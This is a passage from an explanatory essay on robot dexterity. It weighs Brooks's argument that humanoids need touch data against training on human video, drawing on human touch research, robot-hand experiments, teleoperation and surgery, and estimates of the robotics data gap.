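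| Merkel cell complex | 25% | Pressure lasts | Small | Edges, shape and texture |
| Ruffini ending | 19% | Pressure lasts | Large | Stretching of the skin |
| Pacinian corpuscle | 13% | Pressure changes | Large | Fast vibration, including vibration through a tool |

The link between Ruffini endings and the fibres that report stretch is the least certain of the four.

Holding a glass shows what these signals are for. Suppose a thumb and finger squeeze a glass of mass $m$ from opposite sides with force $G$. Friction at each fingertip can support at most $\mu G$, where $\mu$ is lower for slippery surfaces, so the glass stays up only if

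$$G \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

Holding a 400-gram glass takes a grip force of about 2.5 newtons when it is dry ($\mu = 0.8$) and about 6.5 when it is wet ($\mu = 0.3$). Johansson and Göran Westling (1984), in *Roles of Glabrous Skin Receptors and Sensorimotor Memory*, found that people grip slightly harder than the minimum. They start each lift with the force that suited the last one, and correct it about a tenth of a second after touching a more slippery surface. People with numbed fingertips stopped adjusting to the surface. In later work, the pair found that when an object slips, the grip tightens after about 70 milliseconds, too soon to be a deliberate response.

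Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory of the same woman lighting a match. With normal fingertips, she takes a match from the box and lights it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she fails several times to take a match from the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the next one the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, so the delay came from the loss of feeling in her fingertips alone. However, the videos show only one person and are not a controlled experiment.

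### Brooks's argument about touch data

Brooks uses the match to argue that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. The companies are following the example of end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to go from input to output without engineers programming the steps between. Brooks thinks this worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture those signals in a useful form.

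Speech recognition systems inherited methods from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs so they could fit more calls onto one wire. The systems typically cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. People could already understand each other on the phone, which showed that the signal contained enough information.

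Cameras likewise record scenes for people elsewhere to interpret later. The networks that transformed image recognition also keep neighbouring pixels together and apply the same detectors across the whole picture. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Writing captures language for readers far away. Before a language model's training begins, a program divides the text into about 50,000 kinds of word and word-piece. Training then gives each kind a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it.

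Brooks writes, "We do not have such a tradition for touch data." Nobody routinely records, stores, sends or replays touch, so there is no archive to learn from and no equivalent of the phone call for checking whether a recording contains what a hand needs.

He also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. He suspects people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, rather than going straight from sensing to acting as a policy does. Johansson and Randall Flanagan's *Coding and Use of Tactile Signals from the Fingertips in Object Manipulation Tasks* (2009) supports him. They describe a lift as a series of phases, each ending in an event the person expects to feel, such as the fingers meeting the object or the object leaving the table. If the expected signal doesn't come, the person corrects the movement.

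Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers with them when humanoids are coming.

Brooks's argument about engineered inputs is weaker than it was. In 2020, a team at Facebook showed with wav2vec 2.0 that a network can learn useful features of speech from the raw sound wave. The same year, a Google team found that an image network without Fukushima's built-in structure could match or beat the usual kind if it trained on enough pictures. With plenty of data, networks can learn much of the early processing. But both teams had plenty of data because people had used microphones and cameras for decades, and the lack of similar recordings of touch is the stronger part of Brooks's case.

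### Training on video of people at work

Figure and Tesla are betting that robots can learn to use their hands from video alone. Brooks quotes Figure's September 2025 announcement of its "project go big", in which the company said that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video that people film from their own viewpoint. According to a report Brooks cites, Tesla workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and the company trains its Optimus robot to copy them.

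Recording workers with cameras is attractive because it can produce data at scale without robots. Sutskever had complained that robotics had no path to data. Many chores also need little touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks who has proposed a robot Olympics of household tasks, points out that folding towels requires only a hand that opens and closes, precision of one to three centimetres, and a clear view of the cloth.

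Video doesn't show force well, though. A hand holding a steel key with 20 newtons of force looks almost the same as one holding it with 2, because steel doesn't visibly bend and most of a fingertip's flattening happens under light pressure. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* that vision can't reliably supply the force information that touch provides.

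One experiment suggests that video can still make up most of the training data. *Dex-X* (2026) started from human videos and then had a simulated robot hand practise the same tasks, with simulated forces at the fingertips. Copying the person's hand movements onto the robot hand succeeded in 5.2% of simulated attempts, and a stronger imitation method succeeded in 21.9%. The hand that practised with force feedback succeeded in 65.9%. The gain was greatest where contact mattered most. In passing an object from one hand to the other, the success rate was 4.7% with the stronger imitation method and 86.6% after practice.

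The controller behind these figures received the exact position of everything from the simulator, information a real robot doesn't have. The improvement came from practice as well as touch. Even so, the figures support Brooks's claim that movements alone are not enough, but they weaken his conclusion, because people's touch may not have to be recorded if a simulator can supply the forces that the video lacks.

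When Figure presented its Figure 03 robot in October 2025, the company said the robot's fingertips could detect a force equal to the weight of three grams.

### People who lost touch or never had it

Some people manage without the senses that Brooks considers essential. In 1971, Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher, fell ill with a fever and lost all touch and proprioception below the neck. His muscles still worked, and he could still feel heat, cold and pain, but at first he couldn't control his movements at all. Jonathan Cole, the doctor who studied him, describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) how Waterman taught himself to sit, stand, walk and use his hands by watching his body and concentrating on each movement. He went on to hold a job and drive a car, but he fell down if the lights went out.

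Waterman's case shows that sight can replace a great deal, but it replaces some things badly. *Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man* (1982), by John Rothwell and colleagues, describes a man who had lost most of the feeling in his hands through nerve damage. With his eyes shut, he could still touch his thumb to each finger in turn and draw shapes in the air. But his hands were almost useless in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. Without looking, he couldn't keep up a steady force for more than a second or two. He could still drive his old car but couldn't learn to drive a new one, so he bought the old one back. This matters for robots because they have to learn everything from the start.

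People who never had these senses do better than one might expect. Alexander Chesler and colleagues, in *The Role of PIEZO2 in Human Mechanosensation* (2016), examined two patients born without a working copy of the PIEZO2 gene. Their movements were clumsy, and much clumsier when they couldn't see, but they could walk and write.

Brooks could reply to these cases that companies sell humanoids on the promise that they will do people's manual jobs, which requires handling things about as well as people do. Waterman could do ordinary things slowly and with great effort, but a factory would not put him on an assembly line. All these people also had human brains, which could learn to use sight in a new way over many months.

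Unlike Waterman, a robot has good proprioception, which its encoders provide. But it has little or no touch, like the woman with numb fingertips, who was slow but successful. Surgeons also operate through remote-controlled robots that give them little or no feeling of the tissue. The human evidence suggests that a robot without touch could do many jobs slowly if it could see well and had a person's skill, and that it would struggle most with small objects, contacts it can't see and tasks that need a steady force.

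### The same robot with and without touch

Roboticists can test how much touch matters more directly than doctors can, because they can switch a robot's touch off. In one of the *Dex-X* comparisons, the policy succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with touch and 11 of 30 without it. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) describes a hand with touch sensors over much of its surface. Across 600 real trials, this hand did significantly better than versions without touch.

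Touch helps robots more on some tasks than others. *ViTaMIn* (2025) tested a robot gripper on five tasks after training it with sight alone and with sight plus touch. Sight alone had the lowest success rate on every task, but for putting down an orange the rates ranged only from 85% to 100%. The difference was larger for turning a transparent test tube in the gripper and for hanging up a pair of scissors. Another robot system, TactileAloha, fastens Velcro and threads zip ties, which require more touch than putting down an orange. It performed 11% better than existing systems, according to Electronics For You's *Robots Learn To "Feel" Their Way To Smarter Moves*.

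Touch may also shorten training. *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation*, a survey, cites evidence that a hand learning by trial and error needs much less practice when it has touch sensors.

These experiments may favor touch, because the people who run them have usually just built a touch system and have more reason to perfect that version than the one without touch. The experiments also compare the two at a single, fairly small amount of data. None of them tests what happens with a thousand times more video, which is what Figure and Tesla are betting on.

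### The Zhejiang University hand

In the best-known result of 2026, Ye, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University trained a five-fingered robot hand in two stages, which they compare to a person watching a skill and then practising it (*Visual-tactile pretraining and online multitask learning for humanlike manipulation dexterity*).

In the watching stage, people handled objects while wearing gloves with touch sensors. The researchers hid parts of the video and parts of the touch signal, and trained a network to fill them in. To do this, the network had to learn how what a hand looks like goes with what it touches. The touch signal was as simple as possible: each sensor reported only contact or no contact. (The same laboratory had already recorded sight and touch from people handling 182 objects in 10 daily tasks, for Liu, Cui and colleagues' *VTDexManip* (2025).)

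The practice stage took place in simulation, where a separate policy learned each task by trial and error. The researchers then trained a single policy to do all the tasks. They let it act and trained it to choose what the specialist policy for that task would have done at each point. It therefore learned to recover from its own mistakes, which it would not have learned by copying only perfect performances.

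The physical hand had 20 touch sensors and one webcam, which together cost about $250, according to davidlxu's notes on the paper (2026). An ordinary laptop ran the policy, which updated its commands 15 times a second. The five tasks were turning bottle caps, turning taps, sliding levers, and reorienting objects on a table and in the hand. The hand succeeded 85% of the time on 25 everyday objects. It also tried three tasks it had not practised, after the researchers specified which practised task each one resembled. It sharpened a pencil in 9 of 10 attempts, undid a screw in 6, and slid the sleeve off a snack in 8.

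Versions with only sight or only touch levelled off below 70% in training, while the combined version passed 80%. The single-sense versions' performance also dropped much more when they moved from simulation to the real hand, and the sight-only version performed poorly when the lighting changed.

Touch helped, which supports Brooks, but very little of it was enough, which counts against him. The hand turned a tap with 20 on/off sensors, far fewer than the 17,000 mechanoreceptors in a human hand. The sensors were read 15 times a second, so they produced at most 300 bits a second, less than a third of what a single nerve fibre can carry.

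Chip.pl's *Jak nauczyć robota dotyku?* (2026) describes the hand failing to apply the right turning force to small caps, jamming its fingers in a tap handle, and letting objects slide away. The robot sometimes prised caps up with its thumbnail. On/off sensors can't measure how hard a finger is pressing or detect that an object is starting to slip, and a hand that updates 15 times a second may wait 67 milliseconds before it can react, which is about as long as a person's whole reaction to a slip.

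Chip.pl also points out that failing roughly one attempt in six or seven would soon be a problem in real use. Longer jobs fail more often. If each step of a ten-step job works 85% of the time, the whole job works about 20% of the time. *ViTacFormer* (Heng, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanlike hand with sight and touch completed up to 11 steps in a row, over two and a half minutes. To complete all 11 steps even half the time, a hand would have to get each step right about 94% of the time.

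### Sensors and recordings of touch

Engineers can make touch sensors with finer resolution than skin, usually by putting a tiny camera behind a soft pad to record how it deforms. *Scientists develop human-like robotic hand with smart palm-finger coordination* (Shanghai government, 2025) describes a palm with 181,000 sensing points per square centimetre, 754 times as many as human skin. More conventional sensors are far coarser. A device that Changingtek Robotics (2026) sells for recording touch has 2.34 points per square centimetre, about a hundredth of the density of nerve fibres in a fingertip.

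A sensor with finer resolution than skin can still be too slow to detect the signals that matter most in using a tool. A sensor has to take at least two readings per cycle to detect a vibration, so Changingtek's device, which records 30 times a second, misses vibrations above 15 cycles a second. Pacinian corpuscles respond to vibrations of several hundred cycles a second, which is how a person feels a screwdriver slip out of a screw.

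Recordings of touch are growing from a very small base. In 2019, MIT researchers made a cheap glove with 548 pressure sensors and recorded about 135,000 touch maps of a hand holding 26 objects. One of them describes the work in Springer Nature Communities' *Learning dexterity from humans*, noting that vision researchers had millions of labelled images and that nothing similar existed for touch. *Touch in the Wild* (2025) offered 2.6 million pairs of camera images and touch readings, from over 2,700 demonstrations of 43 tasks with a hand-held gripper. That is about 20 times as many readings as the glove produced, although a two-fingered gripper detects much less than a hand.

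These collections are hard to combine because every laboratory's sensors are different. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *HT-Bench* that the variety of sensors, data formats and robot bodies makes it hard to establish a universal benchmark for touch. Photographs from different cameras can train the same network, but a pressure map from a glove and a picture of a dented pad have little in common. The Zhejiang team reduced every reading to contact or no contact, which let its policy work with several kinds of sensor but discarded the information about force and slip that the hand lacked when it failed.

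Some recording devices collect touch data that already fits the robot, because the person handles objects with the robot's fingers. Brooks describes one from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand touches the objects and records the contact with its own sensors. The person feels resistance at the joints but not contact on the skin.

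### The trade-offs in a robot hand

Better touch sensing is of no use if the hand breaks. Lee (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics says that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. According to the article, a machine that fits everything a hand needs into the size of a human hand will be very fragile or very expensive, and probably both.

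Gears show why strength and feeling compete. Suppose a finger's motor has a friction torque $\tau_f$, the gear ratio is $N$, and the fingertip is a distance $r$ from the joint. A push on the fingertip moves the motor, and so becomes detectable through it, only if the force is at least

$$F_{min} = \frac{N\,\tau_f}{r}$$

A motor with a friction torque of 0.2 millinewton-metres, working through a 100-to-1 gearbox, can't detect a force below 0.5 newtons applied 4 centimetres from the joint. That is the weight of about 50 grams. With a 10-to-1 gearbox the limit is 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a grape. Friction in the gears themselves raises the 100-to-1 limit further. But, as in a running leg, the lower ratio needs a bigger motor to press equally hard.

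1X, a robot maker in California, used low gear ratios in the hand it showed in July 2026. Phoenix's *1X发布Neo机器人机械手* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the ratios as about 5 to 1 to 15 to 1, low enough for every joint to double as a force sensor. Polymer tendons pull the fingers, which allows the motors to sit outside them, like the muscles that move human fingers. The hand and wrist together have 25 degrees of freedom, all of them powered. That number alone is misleading, because many hands list degrees of freedom in which they can't exert any real force, 1X's head of product, Dar Sleeper, told reporters, according to Exame's *Novas mãos do robô NEO se aproximam das humanas em força* (2026).

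The skin on the 1X fingertips measures pressure, sideways force and where contact occurs. The company says the hand can detect a grape beginning to slip and cradle it from below without squeezing harder. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (Zhong, 2026) cites a Wired report that engineers preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the video. The video is therefore good evidence about the hardware but weak evidence about what the robot can do by itself.

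Boston Dynamics instead left out the little finger on the hand it introduced for its humanoid Atlas in autumn 2026. The hand has three fingers and a thumb, with 13 degrees of freedom, up from 7 in the previous version. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* reports that Zachary Jackowski, the chief technology officer, had his staff bind their ring and little fingers together for a day. They concluded that they didn't miss the little finger, and the company omitted it because every finger adds cost and another part that can break. Fakti.bg's *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot gets four-fingered hands* reports that the motors are sealed inside the hand, no exposed cables run through the joints, and the hand can carry up to 45 kilograms. A day of office or workshop tasks is a mild test of the little finger, which also helps in gripping a hammer or playing the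 piano, but Atlas will work in car factories.

Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas'ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* reports that Atlas's new hand moved two golf balls around in its palm autonomously but used a drill with a remote operator's help. The article adds that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to have Atlas sort parts from 2028 and assemble them only from 2030. Hyundai evidently expects assembly to be harder.

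Other makers have made different compromises:

| Hand | Drive | Load | Touch | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Sealed motors | 45 kg | Pressure sensors on fingertips and palm | A finger, and some flexibility |
| 1X | Tendons, low gearing | About 9 kg | Pressure and sideways force at the fingertips | Simplicity |
| Agilink OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | Motors directly on the joints | 3 kg held steadily, 8 kg at most | Cameras in the fingertips, 300 points on the palm | Strength |

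The companies reported these loads themselves and probably measured them in different ways. The Agilink hand appears to be the one in a video of a robot splitting a silk thread into strands, threading a needle and embroidering. Splitting silk requires delicate force control, but one rehearsed craft doesn't show how well the hand would handle an unfamiliar drawer of cutlery.

Companies advertise a robot hand's working life less than its other properties. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Factories mostly use suction cups or a 1960s design with two parallel jaws that open and close. Similarly, Valero-Cuevas and Santello note that many users of artificial hands still prefer a simple hook, a centuries-old design.

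They also describe a way to avoid some of the trade-off. Researchers recorded people's hand postures while they imagined grasping various objects, and found that one pattern of joints closing together accounted for over half the variation in posture. Engineers built that pattern into the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, which closes all its fingers with one motor. Like the Yokoi hand, it has springy joints and fits many shapes without sensing. It can't move a coin from palm to fingertips because its fingers can't move separately.

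Even so, the industry is growing quickly. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that Shanghai's World AI Conference listed robot hands as a separate product category for the first time in July 2026. At a robot show in Beijing the next month, robot hands made coffee and detected a feather landing on a palm. However, Xinhua's *From robotic arms to dexterous hands* (2026) identifies the remaining challenge as making the hands reliable and useful outside exhibitions.

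### Robots that learn their own bodies from cameras

Controlling a hand also requires knowing where its fingers are, and cameras may provide this information more cheaply than sensors in the hand. In *Fully Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University surrounded a robot arm with five cameras and let it move at random for about three hours. From the images, a network learned to predict which points in space the arm would fill for any set of joint angles, with an error of about 1% of the arm's working space. The arm used this self-model to reach for targets and avoid obstacles. When the arm was damaged, it no longer matched the model's predictions, so the researchers could detect the damage and update the model with new images.

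That arm still had sensors in its joints. Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues at MIT did without them in *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks* (2025). They sent a robot random commands, filmed what happened, and trained a network to predict how each visible point $x$ on the body moves after a small change $\delta u$ in the motor commands:

$$\delta x = J(x)\,\delta u$$

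To move a fingertip, the controller finds the command change $\delta u$ whose predicted movement is closest to the one needed, then takes a new camera image and repeats. After training, the method needs only one camera. It worked on a conventional robot hand and on a soft, air-driven hand, which has no rigid joints to measure.

This removes much of the calibration that ordinary robots require, and it could make hands cheaper and softer. But like Ian Waterman, the robot controls its body by watching it, so it can't tell where its fingers are when they reach into a pocket. The model also covers only movement, so the robot can't use it to distinguish a light grip from a crushing one. It bears on the wider argument about general intelligence because it is a working version of the body schema that Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe, but nobody has shown that having one helps a robot with anything except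 controlling its body.

### Experiments that could decide between Brooks and the video companies

The most useful experiment would train two versions of a policy for the same hand, one with touch and one without, on steadily larger amounts of human video. If the gap between them closed as the video increased, Figure and Tesla would be right that scale makes up for missing touch. If the version without touch levelled off while the other kept improving, Brooks would be right that it doesn't. The hand would have to sense force, because otherwise neither version would have touch.

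The choice of tasks matters as much as the data, because folding towels would favour video whether or not skilled hands need touch. A fair set would include timed jobs in which the fingers hide the contact, such as fastening a button, finding a key in a pocket or starting a nut on a bolt behind a panel. People with numb fingertips could do the same jobs for comparison. On the match test, a robot without touch that needed half a minute would match a numb person, while one that needed about seven seconds would be strong evidence against Brooks.

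Researchers could then find out how much touch is enough by adding it in steps, from on/off contact to force to fast vibration, and recording where the success rate stops rising. The Zhejiang policy is a good starting point because it already works with several kinds of sensor. If on/off contact and better motors fixed most of its failures, touch would be cheap to add to a robot. If fixing them took something close to human skin, collecting touch data could hold up robotics for years.

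A robot hand also has to last in use, however well it performs in the laboratory. Makers could publish how many hours their hands run before a tendon, gear or fingertip sensor needs replacing, which would show whether a good hand is also affordable. Brooks's forecast will be wrong if anyone makes a profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity before autumn 2035.

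## What can present robots do when a person controls them?

Teleoperation, in which a person controls each of a robot's movements from a distance, is one way to find out whether the robot's body or its software is holding it back. If an operator can get a robot to wash a pan, the robot's arms, motors and cameras are good enough for the task, and whatever stops it from doing it alone must be in its software.

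Some leading robotics researchers conclude that present hardware is good enough for a great deal of work. Karol Hausman co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for controlling robots. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says of robots from more than a decade ago that "if teleoperated, they can clean the entire house". He thinks robots with simple grippers could have been chopping vegetables before now, and that better hands won't help much until the software is as good as a human operator.

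Sergey Levine, another co-founder and a professor at Berkeley, made the same argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. He said that the gap between a person and a robot, "if the robot has a human brain, is actually not that large", and that money and engineering could almost close it. Their company sells no robots of its own, so it depends on this being true, but Levine said it years before the company existed.

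### Housework by remote control

Both men have in mind PR1, a robot that Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger built as students in Kenneth Salisbury's laboratory at Stanford. In a 2008 video, it tidies a living room, puts away toys and brings a beer to somebody on a sofa. According to Stanford's project page, a person was controlling the robot. In *A Case for Robot Learning*, Reddy draws the usual conclusion that robots can physically do useful and complicated things but aren't intelligent enough to do them alone.

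PR1 was simple by present standards. *Towards a personal robotics development platform* (Wyrobek, Berger and colleagues, 2008) describes a wheeled machine with two arms, 25 degrees of freedom and a payload of 5 kilograms per arm. The prototype cost $50,000, according to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*. Springs held up the weight of the arms so that small motors could move them, which made the robot safer around people. The team chose its strength and reach by looking at household objects such as a frying pan, a doorknob and a jug of milk, so it was designed for the kind of task in the video.

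Cheaper machines have since done more. In 2023, Tony Zhao, Chelsea Finn and colleagues built ALOHA, a pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers, for under $20,000. The operator moves two smaller arms by hand, and the robot's arms copy them. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats ALOHA as the representative system for controlling two robot arms remotely. ALOHA's operators could thread a zip tie and slot a battery into a remote control. A version on wheels, Mobile ALOHA, followed in 2024 and cost about $32,000. With a person controlling it, it cooked a meal, made coffee, emptied a dishwasher, did the laundry and made a bed. Neither version has touch sensors.

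These videos are good evidence that motors, grippers and cameras available for the price of a car can do ordinary housework. They are weaker evidence of how well the hardware does it, because they don't show how many attempts the operator needed or what broke during practice.

### Surgery without a sense of touch

Surgery is a harder test, and surgeons have long done it with robots. US regulators cleared the da Vinci robot for operations in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified three-dimensional image of the inside of the patient, and moves two handles that control thin instruments on the robot's arms. Until the fifth version, in 2024, the surgeon could feel almost none of the force on the tissue. Surgeons still used the earlier versions for more than ten million operations, because they learned to judge force by eye from how far tissue dents or how a thread tightens.

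Robotic surgery is the best evidence that sight can replace touch in skilled work, because the stakes are high and the number of operations is large. The conditions are unusually favourable, though. The patient lies still, the view is bright and magnified, an assistant stands at the bedside, and most surgeons already know from open surgery what tissue feels like. The lack of touch also seems to have led surgeons to press harder. When the manufacturer, Intuitive, added force feedback in 2024, it reported that surgeons in preclinical tests pressed on tissue with up to 43% less force.

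A robot can also do some things better than a hand. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) explain why eye surgeons want robots. A surgeon's hand trembles by 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, while a vein in the retina is about 0.1 millimetres wide. A robot can shrink the surgeon's movements and filter out the tremor.

### How much longer a task takes through a robot

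Few studies time the same task by hand and by remote control, and most of those that do also change the tool. Hoxha and colleagues kept the tool the same. Sixteen people (three retinal surgeons, six trainees and seven novices) steered an instrument to five targets inside a simulated eye, both by hand and through a robot that held the instrument. Everyone reached every target without injuring the eye in both conditions. They took an average of 37.2 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot, about three times as long.

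People also used 3.5 times as many separate movements when working through the robot, and their fingers were twice as active. The control handle explains some of this, because its operator had to press a button to switch between aiming the instrument and pushing it in, while a hand does both at once. The force feedback was off, and the researchers had limited how fast and how far the robot could move. Times were still improving at the end of four rounds of practice, so the factor of three is probably too high for an experienced user of this system.

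Zhou and colleagues timed people picking up a pen. Their "Human" baseline, presumably somebody using bare hands, took 7 seconds, and the fastest remote-control method took 31, or 4.4 times as long. *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* (2024) found that people succeeded about as often through the robot as by direct handling but also took much longer. It attributed the delay to the conventional industrial robot, which was too slow for the task.

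The woman with numb fingertips who lit a match for Roland Johansson also took about four times as long as usual. Her delay doesn't show that missing touch explains the robots' slowness, because the robots also had slower arms and awkward controls. Timing people as they use the robot's gripper on a handle could separate these causes, since they would keep their own arms and feel the forces through the handle. Any remaining delay would be due to the gripper, and the rest of the robots' delay to the arm and the controls.

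A remote-controlled robot that worked at a third of human speed would be unsuitable for many jobs, because a person has to control it the whole time. Slowness would matter less for a robot that worked alone. If it ran 20 hours a day at that speed, it would do as much as a person who worked for nearly seven hours without a break.

### What the operator adds

If an operator has done a task by teleoperating a robot, the robot's body is sufficient for that task, at that speed, when a human brain controls it. The conclusion that only software is missing is less secure, because the human brain is very hard to replace.

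Surgeons using the da Vinci robot can judge the force on a thread by how it looks because they have handled thread for years. An operator steering PR1 knows that a bottle is heavy and a cushion is not. Software that replaces the operator has to make up for the robot's poor senses in the same way, from the same camera images. Better senses might reduce the skill needed. The Zhejiang University hand, for example, did clearly better with 20 cheap contact sensors than with sight alone. A robot's body may therefore be good enough for a person to control but not for any software that can be written today.

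The choice of tasks also favours the robot. Benjie Holson's proposed robot Olympics, which Brooks describes, has fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot must hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand. Holson says that operators attempting such tasks lack a standard way to feel forces at the wrist, control of the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and touch. Having skilled operators work through his list with the best robots available would reveal more about present hardware than another laundry video.

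A success in such a trial proves that the robot's body is good enough for the task, but a failure would be harder to interpret. When an operator can't fasten a button through a robot, the cause may be the robot's fingers, the lack of touch, or a control handle that can't convey what the operator wants.

A robot's ability to learn from its operators is also limited by what they can do through it. Holson points out that a robot trained to copy people's remote control will never perform better than they did.

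### Gathering experience on real machines

A robot with a body good enough for a task can still learn the task slowly, because it has to use that body to gather experience in real time. A language model learns from text that already exists, which a computer can process as fast as its chips allow. In 2016, Levine and colleagues at Google ran up to 14 robot arms for two months to collect about 800,000 attempts at picking up objects. The experiment was large for its day but covered only one skill.

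Most robot data now comes from teleoperation. An operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and someone has to put the objects back between attempts. If the operator works at a third of normal speed, each demonstration takes three times as long, and the robot learns to do the task slowly.

A robot could instead practise alone by trial and error, which saves the operator's time but can damage the machine. On Imbue's podcast, Levine predicted that a robot learning to wash dishes this way in somebody's home would wave its arm around, break the window, break the dishes and then break itself. The Robot Report says that running millions of attempts on physical robots "destroys hardware and takes years". Practising in simulation is attractive mainly because it avoids these problems.

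Suppose a company bought 1,000 robots and ran each of them for 20 hours a day by remote control. In a year they would gather

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 365 = 7.3 \text{ million hours}$$

which is about 830 years of experience. Somebody working full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so the company would need some 3,650 operators. At $20 an hour, their pay would come to $146 million. Robots as cheap as PR1 would cost another $50 million, and the company would also have to pay for repairs, floor space and the people who reset the scenes.

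Roboticist Chris Paxton gives a higher estimate in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He thinks running 1,000 robots for a year on a wide enough variety of tasks would probably be a billion-dollar project. The variety adds to the cost, but it is needed because a thousand robots folding towels in one warehouse would mostly record the same thing.

### The 100,000-year data gap

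Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics, gave the best-known estimate of how far robots are behind in training data. In his *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remote-control recordings reported by then held about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount would arrive in 100,000 years.

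Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence agrees that robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from and considers finding one a major open research question (AI Engineer, 2025).

A fleet of 1,000 robots would gather 830 years of data each year, so it would need about 120 years to match Goldberg's total. A fleet of 100,000 robots would need a little over a year, but it would require 365,000 operators.

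These results depend on how many hours a day the imaginary reader spends reading. Goldberg takes his figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't say how many hours he assumes. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) does a similar calculation, assuming 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, and arrives at 100 million hours, which he gives as 20,000 years. Reading without a break would take about 11,400 years, so he seems to assume about 14 hours of reading a day.

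At the same reading speed, 100,000 years of non-stop reading comes to about 20 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount of training data for a large model, since Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Goldberg's figure therefore makes sense if it assumes reading around the clock. At eight hours of reading a day, the gap is 292 million hours, and the fleet of 1,000 robots would close it in 40 years. With Sawtell-Rickson's 100 million hours, it would take about 14. The difference between 14 years and 120 matters a great deal to a company, but even 100 million hours is far more than anybody has collected.

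But the collections have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. Sawtell-Rickson reports that Nvidia trained an open-source robot on 40,000 hours of data. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, from thousands of robots and recording devices, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Ambi's parcel-sorting robots gathered 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels.

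| Data | Hours | Years, round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, first model | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia robot | 40,000 | 4.6 |
| Ambi Robotics, parcel sorting | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 robots for a year (hypothetical) | 7,300,000 | 830 |

If Generalist kept up its pace, it had about 790,000 hours, or 90 years, by November 2026, which is still less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. But Physical Intelligence needed a year to collect what Generalist said it was adding every week, so any estimate of the time needed to reach that total will be much too long if it assumes a constant rate of collection. The hours in the table also aren't equivalent, because Ambi's come from one narrow job and a handheld recording device doesn't capture the movements of a robot's motors.

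### Whether robots need that much data

Years of reading are an odd unit for comparing text with robot recordings, because the recordings can be more repetitive. A minute of reading contains about 390 tokens, nearly all different in meaning from the ones before, while a minute of a robot wiping a table contains thousands of almost identical camera images.

Paxton tries to allow for this. He counts each camera image as only one useful token, at ten images a second, and sets the target at the 2 trillion tokens used for Llama 2. One robot running without a break would need about 6,300 years. He multiplies that by ten, because no robot runs all the time or learns something every second, and rounds up to 70,000 years. A thousand robots bring it down to 70 years. He then assumes that every year of robot data can be stretched tenfold with simulation, and tenfold again with video of people:

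$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

Paxton's starting point is close to Goldberg's, so his optimism comes from the two tenfold savings he applies at the end. He admits he is assuming that these savings multiply. They might not if simulation and video leave out the same thing, such as the forces at the fingertips. He also raises the possibility that contact between gripper and object is the hard part of robotics, which would make real robot data hard to replace.

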